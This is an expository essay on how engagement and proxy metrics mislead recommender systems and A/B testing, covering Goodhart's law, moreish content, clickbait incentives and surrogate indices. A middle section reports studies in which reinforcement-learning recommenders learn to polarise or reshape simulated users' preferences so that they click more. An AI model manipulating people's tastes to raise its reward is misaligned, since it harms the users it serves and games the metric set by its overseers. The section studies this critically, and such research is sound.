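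Imagine a million videos whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The metric is exact for all but 100 of them, chosen at random, whose scores are 5 points too high because of a logging fault. If the system selects the top 1%, it gets 10,000 videos with an average quality of 0.99, because the 100 faulty ones barely lower the average. If it selects the top 100, it gets only the faulty ones, whose average quality is about 0.5, the same as for videos picked at random. The metric correlates with quality across the full million because of the accurately scored videos, all of which the stricter selection excludes.

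A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. With normally distributed errors, one of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. With a power law, where frequency falls as a fixed power of size, it occurs now and then, and in a large catalogue that is often enough. If the error is independent of the true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang get the following results for ever stricter selection:

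| True value | Error | Effect on the true value of what is selected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising, and the metric becomes almost perfect |

They call the law weak when further selection is merely useless and strong when it does harm. The harm arises because, when errors follow a power law, an error known to be large is probably much larger still. For example, errors above any threshold might average 1.5 times that threshold. If items must score at least 10 to be selected, an item with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so the item scores 14.5 on average. A worthless item needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, so it scores 15 on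 average. The worthless items that are selected therefore rank higher on average than those with a true value of 1.

For a bounded goal with power-law errors, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of items than about

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. At a correlation of 0.9 this is nearly half of all items, and at 0.99 it is 14%. To select the top 1% safely, a company would need a correlation of 0.99995. No measure of user benefit comes close to that, and recommenders select far fewer than one item in a hundred. With normal distributions the picture is very different. At a correlation of 0.9, each additional point of the metric still brings 0.81 points of true value on average, however strict the selection.

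El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user is easily influenced. Each item is a number, and the user is most satisfied when it is close to their current preference. That preference is a weighted average of a fixed taste, 0.2, and every item the system has shown them. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the system moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The only choice is the size of the first step.

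The metric simulates this user accurately, except that it underestimates how strongly past items affect the user's preference. Across 100,000 step sizes, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the step size that scored best on the metric, 0.19, gave a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best possible step size, 0.31.

Much of this gap may come from how El-Mhamdi and Hoang score satisfaction. Each round adds 1 / (0.00001 + the squared distance between item and preference), so a miss of 0.1 scores about 100 points and a perfect match scores 100,000. A single round with a miss of less than 0.003 can score 56,539, so most of the best step size's total may come from one or two near-perfect recommendations out of 100. Few real users value a perfect recommendation a thousand times as much as a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that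 the example is not compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

Their theorems don't cover this simulation either, because its error depends on the true value. For dependent errors, they prove only a worst case, in which the selected items can become infinitely bad even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. This can happen when the error's tail is heaviest for the worst items. A company that checked its metric only for bias and noise, even at every level of true value, would miss this problem.

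Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence between the true value and the error makes little difference if both are normally distributed. The true value still rises in proportion to the metric, as long as it varies more than the error does. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between the metric and the true value falls towards zero among the selected items. A weak correlation at the top of a ranking is therefore not in itself a reason to stop optimising.

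Their other case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the least valuable items. Misleading thumbnails are a plausible example, because dull videos benefit most from them. The true value of the selected items then falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a huge error is then unlikely unless the item is nearly worthless. Light tails are therefore not a reliable sign of safety when errors and true value are linked in this way.

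Facebook's ranking score probably had a heavy tail. The few posts with a billion points were very unlikely to be worth millions of times more to their readers than an average post, so most of the difference must have been error. A cap on the score would have prevented such extreme values. Most of X's formula is made up of predicted probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so no post's score can become as extreme.

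### Users with inconsistent preferences

Errors in engagement metrics often come from users doing things they later regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The platform in their model has no advertisements to sell and, like the host, aims only to benefit the people it serves, but it can observe only what they do.

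In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's benefit counts. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. The time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks the impulsive self and the user goes on to the next one without thinking.

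A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1 / (1 − *q*) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) more, which bring no benefit and cost *W* each. Therefore

session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

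When *p* is zero, a longer session means a larger benefit, and the platform is right to maximise engagement. But suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| *p* | Average session (items) | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

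A series of A/B tests would show engagement tripling, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit at first grows with engagement. It peaks when *p* is about 0.29 and falls to zero at about 0.85, where engagement is highest. A platform in this position should make its content somewhat hard to put down, but much less so than would maximise engagement.

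A platform cannot tell from session lengths which case holds, however many sessions it records, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. When *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, the average session has six items and the benefit is 9. Swapping the two values keeps the average at six items but reduces the benefit to 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement can fail to maximise benefit for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen even when users are rational. If watching a video takes time worth 1 to the user, one good video on fixing a tap that is worth 10 gives a benefit of 9. A series of five videos worth 2 each gets five times the engagement but gives a benefit of only 5. Engagement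 is a good enough proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, because maximising it then gives users close to the greatest possible benefit.

To find out which case it is in, a platform can ask people after a visit how worthwhile it was and compare the answers with the length of the session. The benefit rises with length if *q* is larger than *p*, at least among the longer sessions, and falls if *p* is larger. This takes far fewer answers than using surveys to rank every video. The platform can also track how many people visit. A change that lengthens sessions while fewer people visit is probably making the content moreish, which is another argument for Bing's sessions per user. Or the platform can insert a suggested break. If many people leave as soon as they see it, they had probably stayed on impulse.

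Putting more suggestions on a page gives the user's reflective self a better choice, but each is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each suggestion has an independent 10% chance of doing so, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. Choosing the number that maximises engagement will often lead to too many suggestions, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it leads to too few.

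Two of the model's assumptions affect the size of the harm: users know in advance how much a visit will benefit them, and they stay away if it won't. Nobody in the model is therefore worse off on average for using the platform, but real users who underestimate how long they will stay could be. The model also leaves out habit, so it may understate how hard it is to give up a feed that someone has opened every evening for a year.

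### Popular and niche content

Engagement can also be a poor guide when people choose what they want, because a click doesn't show how much they want it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit. Everyone values popular items at 1, plus or minus some random variation. Niche items are worth −1 to most people, but a small share *p* of users, the fans, value them at (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is 99 if 1% of users are fans. Users pick whichever of the two items they value more, or neither if they prefer something else.

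A user shown two popular items picks one of them 84.5% of the time. If one of the items is niche, a user who isn't a fan of it picks one of the two only 75.5% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each type. It tracks the probability that the user is a fan, and switches to two popular items if this probability falls below its starting value. When fans are very rare, a single refusal triggers the switch, so most people see only one niche item. The search therefore loses little engagement. If the platform values each visit 1% less than the one before, it loses 0.12% of its engagement, and the average benefit to users rises by 53.4%.

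The gain is large because the model assumes that niche items are worth more to their fans when those fans are rarer. The fans' share of users multiplied by the value they get is always about 1, which is large compared with the average benefit of 1.86 from two popular items. If 1% of users were fans but valued niche items at only 5, the average benefit could rise by at most about 2%, even if the platform knew from the start who they were. The 53.4% figure is therefore an upper estimate for cases where some recommendations change a person's life. Recommending an online group for people with a rare disease may do that, but recommending a genre of comedy probably won't.

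Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the value of niche items varied continuously between users and the platform knew nothing about these values in advance. The platform explored by showing each user a mixture of item types for a fixed number of visits, then showed only the type that user had picked more often. Engagement and benefit conflicted only when a small minority of users accounted for most of the value of niche items. Even then, a patient platform lost little engagement by exploring.

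This remedy needs no surveys because it assumes that users' choices reveal what is good for them, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues reject. If people choose on impulse, the same procedure will just as efficiently find the users who cannot resist celebrity gossip and show them only that.

### Limited optimisation on real platforms

In several of these examples, a system that stops before maximising the metric does better than one that maximises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender reaches its highest true value when the metric is at 71% of its maximum. In the example with a million videos, picking at random from the top 1% is almost twice as good as taking the top 100.

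But stopping early loses value when the errors are harmless. Suppose true value and error are both normally distributed and the metric's correlation with true value is 0.9. Out of a million videos, the one that scores highest on the metric will average 4.4 standard deviations above the mean in true value, while a random pick from the top 1% will average only 2.4. A company that doesn't know how its errors are distributed can't tell from the metric alone which policy is better or where to stop.

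Restricting how far a system may depart from its existing behaviour doesn't solve this either. One common method is to subtract a penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the old and new choices. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier proof that when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can always reach an arbitrarily high metric value at a low penalty while doing little for the true goal. It can do so by very rarely picking an item whose error hugely inflates its score, which barely changes the feed but greatly raises the average.

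Real platforms rarely maximise one fixed metric as far as they can. X and Facebook have changed their weights many times, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. But that remedy works only if the person who changes the metric cares about what it omits. Facebook's integrity team knew what the points for interactions left out, but its managers would not accept a material loss of those points.

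It is reasonable to assume that attributes compete for limited resources in a feed, where one post takes the place of another. But improving a feed for users doesn't always lower engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose slightly. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, YouTube still had unused attention, and a company in that position can improve both its metric and the attributes it omits.

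The assumption that errors are independent is much less realistic. Creators look for posts that score better than they deserve and make more of them, so the errors grow in response to the metric. The theorems for independent errors therefore apply better to a new metric than to one that creators have had years to study.

None of these papers estimates its key quantities from a real platform's data. Measuring moreishness would require surveys or experiments. The tail of a ranking score is much easier to check, because the platform calculates the score for every post it ranks.

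## Users and creators who change in response to the metric

In most of the models in the previous section, users have fixed tastes, and the question is how well a metric tracks them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender can also raise its metric by changing those tastes. In a passage quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum question, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does better by making the user's preferences more predictable than by looking for items the user likes. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

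Suppose a user clicks on 20% of moderate articles and 15% of partisan ones, but would click on 40% of partisan articles after being shown ten of them. A system that optimizes only for the next click always recommends a moderate article, and gets an average of 6 clicks from 30 recommendations. A system that optimizes for total clicks over all 30 recommends partisan articles and gets an average of 9.5, with 1.5 from the first ten and 8 from the other twenty.

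Russell's argument therefore holds only if the reward adds up over time and the system can learn that the first ten articles led to the later clicks. Learning this requires a record of each user's history and enough users who saw a similar sequence of articles. Russell himself describes a system that maximises only the chance of the next click, and such a system gains nothing by changing users. It may still change them by accident, since reading about a subject can make someone more interested in it.

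The result also depends on how much weight the system gives to later clicks. If each click counts 10% less than the one before, the partisan articles still score higher in this example (2.2 versus 1.9), but if each counts 20% less, they score lower (0.9 versus 1.0).

### From the next click to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning provides the kind of reward that Russell's argument needs. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives each item a probability of being the next recommendation, and tries to maximise

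expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and *γ* the discount, which is 0.9 if each reward counts 10% less than the one before.

YouTube has used an algorithm of this type called REINFORCE. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2018) reports live experiments with it on the site. For each video in a user's history, REINFORCE adds up the discounted rewards that followed and makes the video more likely to be recommended in proportion to that sum. A dull introduction to chess can therefore get credit for the ten chess videos the user watched afterwards, whereas a click model would credit it only for its own click.

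YouTube trains its recommender on logs of past clicks and viewing times. These logs are biased because they cover only videos that earlier versions of the recommender showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that ignored this bias favoured the items in the middle. By the survey's formula, it would earn 5.5 points on average, no more than a random choice.

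The remedy, as in the banks' tests of lifetime value, is to weight each record by the new policy's probability of showing the item divided by the old policy's probability. With this correction, the simulated learner found the best item. Here too, the weights multiply over several recommendations, so estimates for long sequences are unreliable.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recent paper on the same algorithm, still treats planning over a single session as the aim. A system that plans only to the end of a session gets no reward for changing a user's political views over months. This is one reason to doubt that deployed systems carry out long campaigns of persuasion.

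Published tests show little about how well these systems plan. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, found 24 conference papers that tested such recommenders on recorded data. Of these, 22 tested how well the system predicted the next item the user interacted with. This rewards short-term prediction, and Deffayet and colleagues cite evidence that short-sighted systems do at least as well on it as systems built to plan ahead. Such a test can't show whether a system is good at pleasing people over a long period, or at changing them.

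### Tests on simulated users

But a short horizon may not be a complete safeguard. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modeling its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They studied when an algorithm that should ignore the second route takes it anyway.

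One of their tests is a repeated game with two moves, selfish and patient. The selfish move gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current-round score should always make the selfish move, although it would score higher over time by never making it. In a recommender, the patient move corresponds to showing something that makes later clicks easier to get.

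Agents given ordinary training almost always made the selfish move. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned the patient move, although each copy's own learning rule still didn't account for future rewards. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method, made the patient move 80% to 90% of the time in three out of five runs, with its discount set to count only the current reward. Q-learning sometimes explores at random but mostly repeats its last move, so it associated the patient move with the high rewards that earlier patient moves had produced.

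They also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its subject, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate systems trained this way caused less shift than ordinary systems.

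Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows that a different training method can increase the change in users while the metric stays the same. It can't show that news recommenders change people, because the shift was built into the environment. As a remedy, they proposed rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its users, the next one gets the benefit. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

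Companies already do something like population-based training when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. If a version has made its users more predictable by the end of a test, it will score better, even if its ranking model optimizes only for the next click. The effect is probably weak in a test of a week or two. It would be stronger in the year-long tests that critics of short-term metrics recommend, unless the company also measured whether users were better off.

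*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a recommender that plans ahead would learn to polarise people. The recommender shows 30 political articles, one at a time, to each of five simulated users, who range from strong left to strong right. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

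The system received one point per click and learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations identifying which side the user was on. It then showed mainly articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them, and for the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It did the same with partisan users it had not encountered in training. This tactic could not influence the centrist, who got recommendations that matched their original preferences.

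If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the strong-left user to the maximum, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 would get 16.5. The total would be 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then used only the source that had received the most clicks. It earned about as many clicks as the recommender system. They find this worrying because the system learned to manipulate users even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that the company would lose little by giving up manipulation. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and would also polarise the user.

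The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists. But the experiment had only three sources and a known way to polarise people, so the effect was far easier to find than it would be among millions of videos and users whose interests also change for other reasons.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect and prevent such changes before a company releases a system. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices to infer how users' preferences develop, then used it to simulate how people would change under a new recommender.

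To decide which changes are suspicious, they compare a user's new preferences with the user's initial preferences and with "natural" preferences, which the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. An item counts as safer if the user would also have valued it under these other preferences. The penalised system maximises the sum of its recommendations' value under all three sets of preferences, weighted equally.

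They tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are easy to satisfy, and who become more predictable in some regions of taste than in others. The table shows the average totals over a user's visits when the systems trained directly on the simulated users:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted system | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
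|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement but led users to items that were worthless by their original standards. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. A penalised system trained only on the learned model of users had a sum of 15.52, almost as good as the penalised system in the table.

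The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising because the system was trained to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as a new interest in opera that random recommendations would never have prompted. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately designed the simulation so that a system would benefit from changing its users, and they acknowledge that this may not be true of every real platform.

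### Evidence from real viewers

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate users' preferences in practice. Since then, several studies have examined the related question of whether YouTube's recommendations push people towards partisan or extreme views.

Some studies use bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts to resemble viewers with different political leanings. YouTube recommended videos that matched each leaning, and a small but growing share came from extreme or conspiratorial channels, especially for accounts on the far right. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had bots copy the viewing histories of real people and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the bots saw less partisan content than those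 people went on to watch. This suggests that people's own choices accounted for more of their partisan viewing than the recommender did, although earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices.

Studies that use bots can measure what YouTube shows, but not how it affects people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four randomised experiments in which almost 9,000 people got either balanced or slanted recommendations on a video site that imitated YouTube. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy.

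This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against small effects that build up. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes in the first section, even a single comparison between two groups of 4,500 people would reliably detect only a shift of at least about 0.06 standard deviations. A feed that moved people by 0.005 standard deviations a week would go unnoticed in such a test, but if the effect accumulated, it would move them by about a quarter of a standard deviation in a year. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a short experiment can't rule it out, since Pandora's listeners took over a year to respond fully to advertisements.

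The studies also measure political views, but Russell's mechanism could work on any taste. A system could make someone more predictable by turning a general interest in sport into a fixation on one football club, and a survey of policy opinions would not detect the change. The studies also don't test whether a recommender has learned to change people because doing so improves its metric. To test that, researchers would need to compare a system that plans over months with one that optimizes only for the next click, and follow each system's users long enough to detect changes in their tastes.

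### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

There is much less doubt that creators respond to metrics, since publishers told Facebook that they had done so. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this response as a game in which each creator decides how much quality (*q*) and how many gaming tricks (*g*) to put into one piece of content. In their simplest example,

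engagement = *q* + *g*

benefit to the user = *q* − *g* / *t* + *α*

cost to the creator = *q* + *γg*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *α* is the value of the content if the creator makes no effort, and *γ* (not a discount factor here) is the effort a trick takes relative to a unit of quality. Tricks always take less effort than quality. The user refuses anything with a negative benefit, and the platform recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement, whose creator earns 1.

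If tricks take no effort, creators keep adding them until the user is almost ready to leave. To add more, a creator must first improve the content, or the user will refuse it. Better videos therefore have more clickbait, such as sensational titles.

The next table applies the model's formulas to two creators and identical users, with *t* = *α* = 1. It shows the average for the item the user sees.

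| How the platform ranks | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Random recommendations give creators no reason to make an effort or to annoy anyone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations if effortless content, such as a friend's holiday photos, has some value to them (*α* above zero). If effortless content is worth nothing or less, users get no benefit under either rule.

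The result is less clear when users differ. With two types of user, engagement ranking can do better than random recommendations if both types tolerate tricks to a similar degree, but worse if their tolerance differs greatly. When there are many distinct types, each creator aims at one type and can win only a small share of the audience, so it has little reason to invest in quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, so even a company that cared only about engagement would do better to reward quality if it could measure it.

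The table also shows, less intuitively, that average quality falls when tricks take more effort, because creators still need them to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their metrics, as X has done with its weights, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality does not necessarily help users in this model. When tricks go from taking half the effort to taking none, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67, yet the benefit to users falls from 0.08 to zero because creators add enough tricks to cancel out the improvement.

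Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in a sample from their feeds. They used anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model because likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes and quality played no part.

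Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this one assumes that users know in advance how much they will benefit, but viewers who clicked on YouTube's misleading thumbnails did not. When users discover the trick only afterwards, creators can leave them worse off, at least until they learn to stay away.

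## Predicting long-term results from short-term measures

If users need months to learn which videos mislead them, a two-week test will miss most of the damage. Running every test for a year would be hard for platforms with over ten million monthly users, which run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. These figures come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

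Teams therefore look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts how a change will affect a long-term outcome. Bing and YouTube chose theirs mostly by reasoning about what satisfied people do. Many teams now use data to estimate how well each measure predicts the outcome. Google did this early on for search advertising, using the relevance of ads and the quality of the pages they linked to to predict how a change would affect people's long-term willingness to click on ads.

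### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many short-term measures into one prediction, the surrogate index. The method needs past records that include the long-term outcome, and a short experiment that doesn't. From the past records, an analyst estimates

index(*s*, *x*) = average long-term outcome of users with short-term behaviour *s* and background *x*

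The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment:

predicted long-term effect = average index in the new version − average index in the old version

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such predictions. The experiment must assign versions at random, or as good as at random. The link between short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome must be the same in the past records as in the experiment. And the change must affect the outcome only through the short-term measures, so that among users with the same behaviour and background, those who saw the new version do no better or worse later than those who saw the old one. This last assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to defend.

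Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, uses likes as an example in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. Spotify's long-term goal is often retention, and someone who likes a song probably intends to come back and listen to it again, so likes seem to be a good surrogate for retention. But a team can also get more likes by making the like button bigger.

Suppose that 70% of users who like at least five songs in their first two weeks still use the service after six months, compared with 50% of the others. With the old button, 40% of users reach five likes, so the average index is 58%. The bigger button raises that share to 50%, and the index rises to 60%. If the bigger button only adds likes from people who would otherwise not have bothered, actual retention stays at 58%. The additional likers still have a retention rate of 50%, so retention among all users with at least five likes falls from 70% to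 66%. Surrogacy has failed because two users with the same number of likes now have different chances of staying, depending on which button they saw.

The index would also make the false gain look certain. Actual retention is either 0% or 100% for each user, while the index is either 50% or 70%, so it varies much less between users. By the first section's rule of thumb for sample sizes, a team would need about 9,700 users in each version to detect a two-point change in actual retention, but only about 400 to detect it in the index. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such narrow margins of error reflect only the statistical uncertainty that remains if the assumptions hold.

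*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two ways in which surrogacy can fail. First, the change may affect the outcome by a route that the short-term measures don't capture. For example, announcing a price rise could leave likes unchanged but make people cancel later. Adding more short-term measures helps with this problem. Second, something unobserved, such as a love of music, may affect both the short-term behaviour and the outcome. More measures may not help with this confounding, which can even lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises engagement but lowers retention.

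The index can work well when a company does not design its changes around the surrogates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of which customers a firm should target, compared the index with the firm's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the average effect. By contrast, choosing customers by their revenue over one to six months did not detectably outperform the firm's existing practice.

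### Differences between users and differences between tests

A surrogate index built from past records relies on differences between users. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to still be using it next year, but a feed that gets someone to spend another hour on it does not give them more free time. Most of the workshop's participants from media platforms doubted they could ever remove this kind of confounding. The same problem appeared in Pandora's advertising data, where standard methods applied to ordinary listeners greatly overstated the effect of ad load.

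A team needs to know whether changes that raise likes also raise retention. It can check by comparing the effects on both metrics across past experiments that ran long enough to measure them. In the example above, likes would correlate strongly with retention across users, but tests that only enlarged buttons would show no relationship between the two effects.

Even this comparison can mislead if the true effects are small. Random assignment never produces two identical groups. If one group happens to get more music lovers, it will have more likes and better retention regardless of the change's effect. A company could plot the measured differences in likes against those in retention for a set of tests in which nothing changed, and still find a clear upward trend.

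The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose likes have no effect on retention, but across users each additional like goes with an additional 0.5 points of retention. If the true effects on likes have a variance of 1 across tests and chance adds a variance of 4, a regression of one measured effect on the other gives a slope of

(0 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.4

instead of zero. With ten times as many users in each test, chance adds a variance of only 0.4 and the slope drops to 0.14.

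Larger tests are therefore one remedy, but teams compete for users to test on. Another is to randomly split the users in each test into two halves and compare the effect on likes in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The halves have independent errors, so the false slope disappears. Noise in the effect on likes still makes a genuine slope look too small, so the analyst has to correct for that. Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers at Netflix developed estimators for "weak" experiments, whose effects are small compared with the noise, by measuring the error and subtracting it.

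Netflix has also tried to evaluate proxies without addressing causation. Its researchers take a decision rule, such as launching whenever a certain proxy rises, and use separate data from past tests to estimate how much the rule would have improved the long-term metric. This may be enough for a manager choosing between proxies, provided that future tests resemble past ones.

### The trade between sensitivity and agreement

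A proxy that agrees perfectly with the long-term goal is useless if a test can't detect any change in it. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in one formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term goal, which works out as

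quality = agreement / √(1 + noise / spread)

Agreement is the correlation across tests between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the goal. Spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests, and noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy in a given test. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test, so the best proxy depends on the test's size.

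Suppose clicks have an agreement of 0.5 with the goal, and return visits have an agreement of 0.9. In a test with 100,000 users per version, the noise equals the spread for clicks but is 14 times the spread for return visits.

| Users per version | Quality of clicks | Quality of return visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A small team would make better decisions using clicks, although they are much less closely related to the goal. Critics often blame the use of clicks on carelessness, but this gives it a statistical justification. Larger tests let a company benefit from using the more closely related measure instead, because clicks can never do better than 0.5 however many users it adds.

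Tripuraneni and colleagues also build composite proxies. Finding the best weights is the same mathematical problem as choosing investments with the highest return for their risk. The method won't give high weights to two proxies that nearly duplicate each other, just as an investor gains little from two shares that always move together. They estimate agreement and spread from noisy past results by fitting a statistical model that separates true effects from chance. They applied the method to 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system and report that their composite proxies compared favourably with several alternatives.

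Google's related work on "Pareto optimal proxy metrics" looks for combinations of metrics that no other combination beats on both sensitivity and agreement. It leaves people to choose among them rather than merging the two requirements into one number. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on scoring the reliability of proxies, the combinations found this way were eight times more sensitive than the long-term metric.

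Both approaches learn from past tests, so they assume that the next test comes from the same population. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, although they found no significant evidence against it in their data. A team can violate it by designing changes to suit the proxy. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications will raise 7-day engagement, but the past tests didn't include them, so the link to 60-day engagement may no longer hold.

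Schultzberg has seen something similar in real experiments. A team shipped changes that raised a proxy by 20%, but when the long-term data arrived, the long-term metric had barely moved. He gives no other figures, and he was writing on a site that markets Spotify's experimentation software, so this evidence is anecdotal. He adds that models of lifetime value can make the problem worse, because teams often don't know what goes into them. If such a model relies heavily on likes, a team can raise predicted lifetime value by enlarging the like button and believe it has helped the business.

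He advises using proxies to check a change but not to design it. A better recommendation algorithm should bring more likes because the music is better. For larger changes, Spotify often releases the new version to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old one for several weeks so it can measure retention at, for example, six weeks.

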